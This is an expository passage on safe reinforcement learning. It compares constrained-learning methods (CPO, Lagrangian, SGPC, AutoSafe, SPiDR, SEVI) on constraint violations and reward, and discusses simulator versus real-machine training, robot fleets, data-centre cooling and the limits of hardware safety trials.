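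Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final return, the final cost and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. Here the cost rates are 0.03, 0.02 and about 0.01. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. Dividing by steps allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although a very long run can dilute early harm. Ray and colleagues concede that a steady cost and a wildly varying one can give the same rate.

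Those swings can be large. Sootla and colleagues measured costs during training on a task where a car had to reach a goal. With a PID Lagrangian method, the average cost per episode was 13.7, compared with 19.9 for an unconstrained agent. But the worst 1 per cent of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 68 for the unconstrained agent. A method that limits CVaR had an average cost of only 1.0, but costs in its worst 1 per cent of episodes were at least 39.

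*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring how long violations last by taking the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. In the hardest of the paper's own tasks, an agent had to get around a forbidden area with a cost budget of 5. CPO and WCSAC, the CVaR version of SAC, both had a cost rate of 0.11. WCSAC's final policy had almost zero cost, while CPO's had a cost of 8.3 and failed. Yet in the last third of training, the longest unsafe stretches covered about 50 per cent of an episode for WCSAC and 20 per cent for CPO. The measure takes the worst episode in each batch, and CPO's batches contained ten episodes to WCSAC's one, so the comparison, if anything, favoured WCSAC.

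A method can have short unsafe stretches and still exceed its safety budget. In an easier version of the task, an agent trained with a Lagrangian method drove straight through the forbidden area. Its unsafe stretches were brief because it took the shortest path, but it ended well over budget. All these results come from three training runs per method.

### CPO against Lagrangian methods

The first Safety Gym results surprised Ray and colleagues, one of whom had introduced CPO two years earlier. They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and of TRPO, the trust-region method on which CPO builds. These are averages over 18 tasks, with three runs each, as multiples of the figures for ordinary PPO:

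| Method | Return | Cost above budget after training | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The ranking rule places any agent that breaks the budget below every agent that keeps it, so the Lagrangian methods won clearly. But their return was at least 70 per cent lower than that of their unconstrained versions, and they still did about a quarter as much harm during training. CPO kept most of the return but went far over budget.

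*GUARD* reported the same safety ranking and a similar trade-off between safety and reward. CPO-type methods earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained learning, while Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms. The ranking doesn't always hold, though. CPO had a lower cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian on all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks that Eckel and colleagues tried. Their Lagrangian method started with a multiplier of 0.001, which is almost no penalty, so it may have taken a long time to start avoiding violations.

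### What a tighter budget costs

Researchers have since proposed many better ways to adjust the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, for example, reports up to 74 per cent fewer violations than earlier Lagrangian methods. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the rankings of such methods depend on the budget.

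The researchers trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They plotted return against cost for each multiplier to estimate the Pareto frontier, the highest return available at each level of cost. The frontier's slope at each point is the return lost per unit of cost removed. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the standard update and a PID update, at two cost limits per task. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps, and the study used about 57,000 hours of processor time.

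No method was best in every setting. Over the last 5 per cent of training, the standard update's average cost exceeded its budget in 4 of the 16 settings, never by more than 11 per cent. The fixed multiplier and the PID update each exceeded the budget in 7. In one case the PID update had a cost of 27.5 against a budget of 10. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting and left out the derivative term, so this is weak evidence against PID control in general. Results also varied so much between runs that a method could stay within budget on average but still produce individual policies that exceeded it. The researchers suggest that designers might train with a stricter budget than they need.

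The loss in return from a tighter budget varied even more than the ranking. When Point had to reach goals, tightening the budget from 25 to 10 cut the standard method's return from 22.8 to 6.6. For a hopping robot with a speed limit, tightening it from 400 to 25 left the return at about 1,683. The second comparison may understate the effect of tightening, because the standard method made poor use of the looser budget. With the budget of 400, a fixed multiplier achieved a return of 1,980, although it slightly exceeded the budget.

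### The price also depends on the algorithm

PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Off-policy methods such as SAC and TD3 reuse stored experience, which reduces the data they need but can make costs oscillate around the budget. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute this partly to the multiplier, which falls once the policy is within budget. They add that a critic trained mostly on unsafe behaviour may give unreliable estimates once the policy becomes safe.

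Their remedy gives the actor a safer example to follow. Suppose the delivery robot's actor proposes a speed of 0.6, and the cost critic predicts that this exceeds the budget. The algorithm samples nearby speeds and picks the one that best combines a low predicted excess with closeness to 0.6, perhaps 0.48. A term in the actor's loss then pulls the proposal towards 0.48. This term has its own multiplier, which grows whenever the algorithm finds a safer speed nearby and doesn't shrink when the policy becomes safe, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again. The robot still carries out its own proposals during training, so SGPC doesn't protect it as a safety filter would.

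Liu and colleagues trained SGPC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each, and tested every final policy for 100 episodes. The SAC version's average cost stayed within the budget of 25 in all eight tasks, ranging from 0 to 14.4. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in four. SGPC also earned more reward in five tasks, and in two others it earned about 9 and 10 per cent less but halved the cost. In the remaining task, SAC-Lagrangian earned more only by far exceeding the speed limit. The tables report costs after training, so they don't show how much harm either method did while learning.

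Ordinary TD3-Lagrangian, one of their baselines, kept nearly all its reward under a tighter limit on the same goal-reaching task that Spoor and colleagues used. It earned 23.5 with a budget of 25 and 22.7 with a budget of 5, at an average cost of 4.1. A policy that is both safe and productive therefore seems to exist, and PPO's loss of about 70 per cent seems to have come largely from failing to find it. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but Spoor and colleagues also found in preliminary tests with SAC that off-policy learning produced different trade-offs. Their frontiers describe what PPO can achieve, and the reward that must be given up to meet a limit may be much smaller.

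Learning from less data also reduces the total harm. TD3-Lagrangian learned this task in 3 million steps, while PPO used 35 million. An agent that took exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode, the usual limit, would take 75,000 in the shorter run and 875,000 in the longer one.

### Constraints, blends and filters on the same tasks

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, compared several families of methods at once. Their own method, AutoSafe, carries out a blend of two actions:

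(1 − w) × learner's action + w × fallback controller's action

The weight w depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary:

w = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The agent learns the sharpness p. At m = 0.5, the fallback controller has a weight of 0.38 if p is 1 and 0.08 if p is 5. At the boundary, the fallback controller takes over completely.

Suppose the delivery robot's learner proposes a speed of 0.45 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, while the fallback controller would drive at 0.25. If the fallback has weight w = 0.38, the robot drives at 0.37 on average, and the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.06. Raising the learner's proposal by 0.1 raises the actual speed by 0.06, so the actor still receives a gradient, which projection onto a limit would have removed.

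The four simulated tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, controlling blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a goal and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. Each cell gives the average return and then the number of violations during training, over five runs:

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety method | 479; 74 | −155; 24 | 1; 2,437 | 602; 1,896 |
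| Lagrangian | 475; 99 | −193; 24 | 0; 262,756 | 18; 17,825 |
| Penalty near the boundary | 475; 19 | −196; 20 | 0; 8,391 | 409; 2,082 |
| Learned correction to fallback | 478; 16 | −503; 48 | 0; 1,259 | 1,494; 523 |
| Blend tuned for reward | 474; 40 | −384; 0 | 89; 47,150 | 477; 961 |
| Barrier-function filter | 448; 44 | −143; 13 | 132; 877 | 13; 17,502 |
| Switch to fallback | 385; 0 | −124; 0 | 18; 50 | 1,881; 0.2 |
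| AutoSafe | 478; 0 | −131; 0 | 741; 0 | 2,015; 0 |

The Lagrangian method broke the limits more often than plain SAC on three of the four tasks. It had little time to learn from these violations, since training lasted 100,000 to 1 million steps, far fewer than in Spoor and colleagues' study.

AutoSafe and the switching method started with a large advantage because engineers had already designed their fallback controller from a model of each system. Cao and colleagues also tested that controller by itself. It scored about 1,417 with the four-legged robot, more than twice as much as SAC. On the glucose task it scored between −130 and −142, about as well as AutoSafe, so learning added almost nothing there. The learned correction and the reward-tuned blend also used this controller, but on glucose both did much worse than the controller alone.

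The barrier filter's results are weak evidence of how barrier filters perform in general. Its solver often found no permitted action near the boundary, and Cao and colleagues didn't tune it further. On the cart-pole, the barrier function was just the distance to each limit, which doesn't account for momentum.

### Where the reward goes

A conservative safe set can directly reduce reward. AutoSafe's zero violations on the two harder tasks depended on a safety threshold of 0.5, which makes the fallback controller take over well before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region. With a threshold of 0, the four-legged robot earned a return of 3,485 and had about one violation per training run. Raising the threshold to 0.5 eliminated that violation but reduced the return by 42 per cent. The same change raised the quadrotor's return from 498 to 741, so caution can also help an agent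 learn.

Lost gradients, the problem behind action aliasing, can also hold back learning. Cao and colleagues tested this on a cart-pole whose fallback controller always steered towards the centre of the track, while the learner's target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. With a hard switch between the learner and the fallback controller, the learner at first needed fewer interventions. But for the two targets away from the centre, progress stopped after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors grew rapidly. AutoSafe continued to learn with all three targets.

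An agent that stays close to its fallback policy may also never visit the states where it could do better. When Cao and colleagues kept the reward-tuned blend close to the fallback controller, it acted safely but barely improved on the harder tasks. When they gradually reduced the controller's weight, violations became frequent and the learner still made little progress.

The barrier filter was too slow for the four-legged robot, which needs a new action 200 times a second, or every 5 milliseconds. The filter took 8.9 milliseconds per action because it solved an optimisation problem at every step, while AutoSafe took 2.8 and plain SAC 2.3. The filter would have been fast enough for the quadrotor, which needs 50 actions a second, or one every 20 milliseconds.

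Preventing violations need not reduce reward if the best policy is already safe. In the main cart-pole task, the target was 0.1 metres from the centre and the limits were at 0.5 metres, so a policy could balance the pole well without going near them. Plain SAC earned 478.6 after 74 violations, and AutoSafe earned 477.7 after none. In the speed-limit tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, by contrast, going faster always earns more, so a limit on speed must reduce reward. Ray and colleagues also checked that reward and safety really conflicted in Safety Gym's tasks. Results from these benchmarks may therefore overstate the lost reward in ordinary applications, where the limits are often well away from efficient behaviour.

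### What a fair test would hold fixed

Every method in a comparison should start with the same knowledge. In Cao and colleagues' tasks, the Lagrangian learner could first learn to imitate the fallback controller, and the results could also show how that controller performs on its own. Comparisons with SOOPER and ATACOM-DC are also unequal, because SOOPER starts from a trained fallback policy and ATACOM-DC starts with a model of the robot's dynamics. When only one method needs a model, researchers should report what building it required.

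A count of violations should start with the first data collected for the method, including data from warm-up periods, recorded random actions and tuning. Dalal and colleagues, for example, reported zero violations but did not count any from the random actions used to train their safety layer. Spoor and colleagues used 250 training runs per task to search for a good fixed multiplier, which would be impractical on a real machine.

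Liu and colleagues compared SGPC with CPO and another on-policy method over the same number of steps, but the last two were still improving on several tasks when training stopped. It would be more informative to report how much harm each method did before it first reached a given return. The test should also use several budgets, the same control frequency for every method and enough runs to estimate the worst episodes as well as the average. None of the comparisons above meets all these conditions.

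## Learning on the physical machine or in a simulator

Most of the violations in these comparisons happened in simulators, where they did no harm. This is the main argument for letting an agent make its mistakes in simulation and then giving the real machine a fixed policy. Simulated practice is also fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports running 5 million training steps with SAC in under an hour on a single graphics card. A real robot that takes 50 actions a second would need almost 28 hours of continuous operation for the same number of steps.

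The opposing argument is that a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include, and that real machines change. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, had no accurate simulator of the plants they wanted to control. Dirt and mineral deposits made the plants' chillers less efficient over months, until a cleaning restored their efficiency at once. Temperature sensors drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated them. Over time, a policy fixed on the first day would be controlling a plant that no longer behaved as it had then.

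### Averaging over simulators, or planning for the worst

Domain randomisation is the usual way to prepare a policy for a machine that the simulator doesn't match exactly. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain property, such as friction or mass, and trains the agent in many copies of the simulator with different values. With a safety budget d, As and colleagues write the problem as

maximise E[J_ξ(π)] subject to E[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d

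where ξ is one set of physical properties, J_ξ and C_ξ are the policy's expected return and cost in the simulator with those properties, and E is the average over all the sets. Robust planning replaces the average cost with the cost in the worst simulator.

Suppose the delivery robot collides on a wet floor above a certain speed, but its designer doesn't know that speed. The designer builds five simulators, with the limit set at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The true limit is 0.5, and the robot is allowed at most 0.05 collisions per trip.

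| Speed | Simulators with a collision if wet | Average simulated cost | Worst simulated cost | Real cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 5 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.56 |

If the robot has to choose a single speed, domain randomisation picks 0.6. This speed is within the budget on average, but on the real floor the robot collides twice as often as allowed. Robust planning picks 0.4, which is safe but gives a lower return. Both choices depend on the range of simulators. If the true limit were 0.3, the robot would collide at either speed.

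As and colleagues acknowledge that robust methods can come with proofs of safety, but find them hard to scale and say that they usually require large changes to the way people train policies. SPiDR keeps the average and adds a penalty to the cost. It rests on a bound in which the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus the average of

γL/(1 − γ) × D(s, a)

Here D is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the real machine would produce, and L is how fast the expected future cost can change with the state. As in MOPO's theory, small model errors can matter a lot when γ is close to 1.

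Measuring D requires data from the real machine. SPiDR therefore runs the same action from the same state in several simulators, sums the variances of the next state's components, and adds λ times that sum to the cost. This penalty is close to MOPO's, except that it applies to cost and compares simulators that engineers built.

Suppose all five simulators start with the same wet floor, and the next state is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The variance of the next state is 0.24 at speed 0.6 and 0.16 at 0.5. Since one floor in ten is wet, λ = 1 raises the average cost at 0.6 from 0.04 to 0.064, which is over budget. It raises the cost at 0.5 from 0.02 to 0.036, which is within budget, so the robot slows to 0.5. With λ = 2, the cost at 0.5 is 0.052, which is over budget, so the robot slows to 0.4, the same speed as under robust planning.

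The safety proof holds only if λ is large enough and the real machine is not too different from the simulated ones. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, they all agree and the penalty is zero, just as learned models can share an error.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, using policies trained only in simulation. Plain domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR stayed within it. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the plain policy drove faster and often overshot its target. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward in the move to hardware. RAMU, a robust method, followed commands in only 12 per cent of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest. The researchers used RAMU's default settings, so this result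 is weak evidence of how well a tuned version would do.

### SEVI: checking danger and evidence in one pass

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) let a robot learn on the real machine, but a network checks each action first. The network estimates both the risk of a future violation and how much evidence supports that estimate. An ensemble can do this too, but it has to run several networks. On the real robot, the single network took 2.6 milliseconds per check and an ensemble took 8.2.

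For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, from which

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and epistemic uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

The number ν measures the strength of the evidence for m. If m is −2.2, the risk is 0.1. With α = 3 and β = 2, the uncertainty is 0.1 when ν is 10 and rises to 1 when ν is 1. In the hardware task, SEVI intervenes if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. It would allow an action with ν = 10 and block one with ν = 1, even though both have an estimated risk of 0.1.

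The network learns from one-step targets, as an ordinary critic does, but its loss has an extra term that penalizes strong evidence for a wrong prediction. When the network blocks an action, a recovery policy takes over until the task policy proposes an acceptable one. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy beforehand on recordings of people steering the robot away from failures. They used 200 recordings for the hardware task.

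They used two simulated tasks and one real one. In the first, a robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. In the second, it carries a square nut to a peg. In the third, a real Franka arm inserts a USB connector while avoiding parts of a motherboard and excessive force. Each cell gives the average number of unsafe events in a training run, then the final success rate:

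| Method | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 270; 67% | 450; 52% | 56; 71% |
| Earlier method, risk only | 220; 75% | 358; 61% | 35; 68% |
| SEVI, risk only | 234; 77% | 360; 63% | 32; 66% |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 154; 81% | 310; 67% | 15; 83% |

Because the last three methods shared the same recovery policy, differences in their results reflect the check. Without the uncertainty test, SEVI did about as well as the earlier method, so the test probably accounts for most of the improvement.

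The arm was still far from safe, since 15 unsafe events in three hours is one every 12 minutes. Each method had only three hardware sessions of three hours. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects or moved the cable, the network detected 57 per cent of unsafe USB runs, compared with 82 per cent under familiar conditions. The network had also learned from recorded failures, which are not included in the counts of unsafe events. Shithil and Liu do not guarantee zero violations.

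### Ninety-six robots and the people beside them

A fleet of robots can gather experience faster than a single robot by pooling it. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed AgiBot G2 robots on five tasks, with up to 96 robots sharing one policy. The hardest task, which takes two to three minutes, was to pack a phone, its case, a manual, a cable and a charger into a box and close the lid.

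The policy first learned by copying human demonstrations, which gave an average success rate of 36.3 per cent over the five tasks. Operators then watched the robots work and took control when something went wrong. The average success rate rose to 81 per cent during this stage. In the successful runs, the share of recorded frames in which people controlled the robots ranged from 40 per cent for charging a phone to 75 per cent for arranging flowers.

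In the next stage, the operators stopped giving demonstrations and corrections. They labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, watched for safety problems and reset the scene. After a failure, the algorithm takes roughly the last three seconds of the attempt, searches successful attempts for similar moments, and trains the policy more often on the actions that worked in those moments. The method has no critic and does not estimate uncertainty, so it is closer to selective imitation than to the other algorithms for continuous actions.

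This stage raised the average success rate to 97.3 per cent. The rate for phone packing rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent over 120 trials on two robots that had taken no part in training. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one working day, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch. Hardware, computer and network faults interrupted 22 of them, but took up only 1.3 per cent of the fleet's working time.

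More practice on real machines didn't always help. With eight robots, the new policy was worse at phone packing than the one it started from, possibly because small fleets have too few successes to cover the ways the policy fails. With 16 robots, success reached 86.7 per cent, but it was only 64.2 per cent when the algorithm sampled successful runs evenly instead of searching for moments that resembled failures.

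The result supports learning on the physical machine when an attempt is easy to repeat and a person is there to stop it. It provides less evidence about dangerous exploration, because the policy was already fairly competent before it began learning from its own attempts. The robots were also all of one type and worked at one site.

### Cooling data centres

The best-known deployed case is the cooling of Google's data centres, for which Gamble and Gao (2018) gave the operator's own account in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. The system controlled the cooling directly, whereas an earlier one had only recommended actions for staff to carry out. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system estimated its confidence in each action, discarded those in which it had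 low confidence, and searched the rest for the most efficient one that met the safety constraints.

The system checked the chosen action twice, first in the cloud against a list of constraints from the operators, then in the data centre against the local controller's own limits. Operators could take over at any time, and control returned automatically to a neutral state after a violation. Gamble and Gao also deliberately kept the system within a narrow range of settings, which reduced the savings. At launch, cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30 per cent better. Because this comparison is with past performance rather than with another controller running at the same time, changes in weather or equipment may have contributed to the improvement.

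The fullest technical description of such a system is in the 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane. They describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. At each step, it draws 100,000 settings that satisfy the fixed limits on actions, and an ensemble predicts the consequences of each. It discards a setting unless

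μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the predicted value of a constrained quantity, σ is the ensemble's disagreement, and u is the limit. With a limit of 22 degrees and α = 2, the algorithm rejects a setting predicted to reach 21 degrees if σ is 0.6. It is then pessimistic about energy use when it wants to save energy, and optimistic when it wants to explore.

Luo and colleagues retrained the ensemble every day on data from the real plant. The old controller's records were of limited use because it had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned not to use those settings. The agent produced more varied data when it controlled the plant, but only about 300 examples a day.

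They tested the agent on two plants for three months each, alternating it daily with Trane's controller, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used 9 per cent less energy than Trane's controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and met the constraints about as often. This is stronger evidence than the 2018 figure because both controllers ran over the same period. However, the constraints allowed small violations, and people adjusted the constraints during the trials.

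*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts these two trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but excludes Google's data centres on the grounds that no public primary source confirms the type of controller. Luo and colleagues' remark offers some confirmation, though the word "similar" leaves room for doubt. A separate Google system is better documented. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent with little prior knowledge learned to regulate temperature and airflow safely on a live server floor after a few hours of exploration.

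Later reports of savings vary widely. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a production data centre from a policy that learned from records. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites 3 to 5.5 per cent for SAC in a tropical one, and describes deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators in judging their own sites. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) says that researchers rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

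### How much a hardware trial can show

A few successful trials do not rule out a high failure rate. SPiDR's policy completed all ten of its trials on the Go1 without a fall, but a robot that falls in a quarter of its trials would still complete ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that failures occur in fewer than one trial in 1,000.

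A fleet could run that many. The phone-packing robots made more than three times as many attempts in one day, but their policy kept changing, so a morning test couldn't be used to certify the policy running that afternoon. Test results for a fixed policy can be combined as long as the machine stays the same. An agent that keeps learning needs a new test after each update, or a filter whose safety doesn't depend on the policy.

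The hazards were also mild. The race cars in the tests of safe expansion could brush against tyres, and the cooling plants could briefly exceed a limit. A method that handles such hazards well might still be too risky for a machine that can injure someone at the first mistake. Human supervision also makes safety harder to judge, because an operator may stop a robot just before it breaks something. Such a trial shows only that the robot and the operator are safe together, so researchers should report every intervention alongside the violations.

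### Choosing for a particular machine

Engineers can first check whether the real machine behaves like any of their simulators. Suppose that, at a speed of 0.3, the delivery robot's five simulators predict clearances of 0.3 to 0.5 metres on a wet floor, but the robot measures 0.1 metres on a newly polished one. The real clearance is outside the simulated range, so neither the average nor the worst simulator is a reliable guide.

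*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes testing a policy in stages. After training in a simulator and tests with real hardware in the loop, the policy runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and its decisions are logged but not carried out. This is safe, and it can reveal faulty sensor readings or absurd decisions. But the plant responds only to the existing controller, so the log can't show what the policy's actions would have done. Engineers have to learn that from small, supervised changes to the real settings.

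The most direct test of whether continued learning helps would alternate a fixed policy with one that keeps learning, on the same machine, over at least one full cycle of wear and maintenance. If the fixed policy performed as well, further learning would add risk for no benefit. Luo and colleagues found this kind of comparison infeasible during their three-month trials because each policy had to run long enough to encounter a range of conditions.

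Even if the learning policy did better, its advantage would have to outweigh the harm it did while learning. Suppose a fixed policy drives the delivery robot at 0.4, and learning in the corridor would raise its speed to 0.5 but cause ten collisions, each with a harm of 100. The robot would earn an extra 0.64 per trip at the higher speed, so it would need about 1,560 trips to make up for the collisions. If the floor changed every 1,000 trips and the robot had to learn again each time, the fixed policy would be better, unless one of the changes made 0.4 unsafe.
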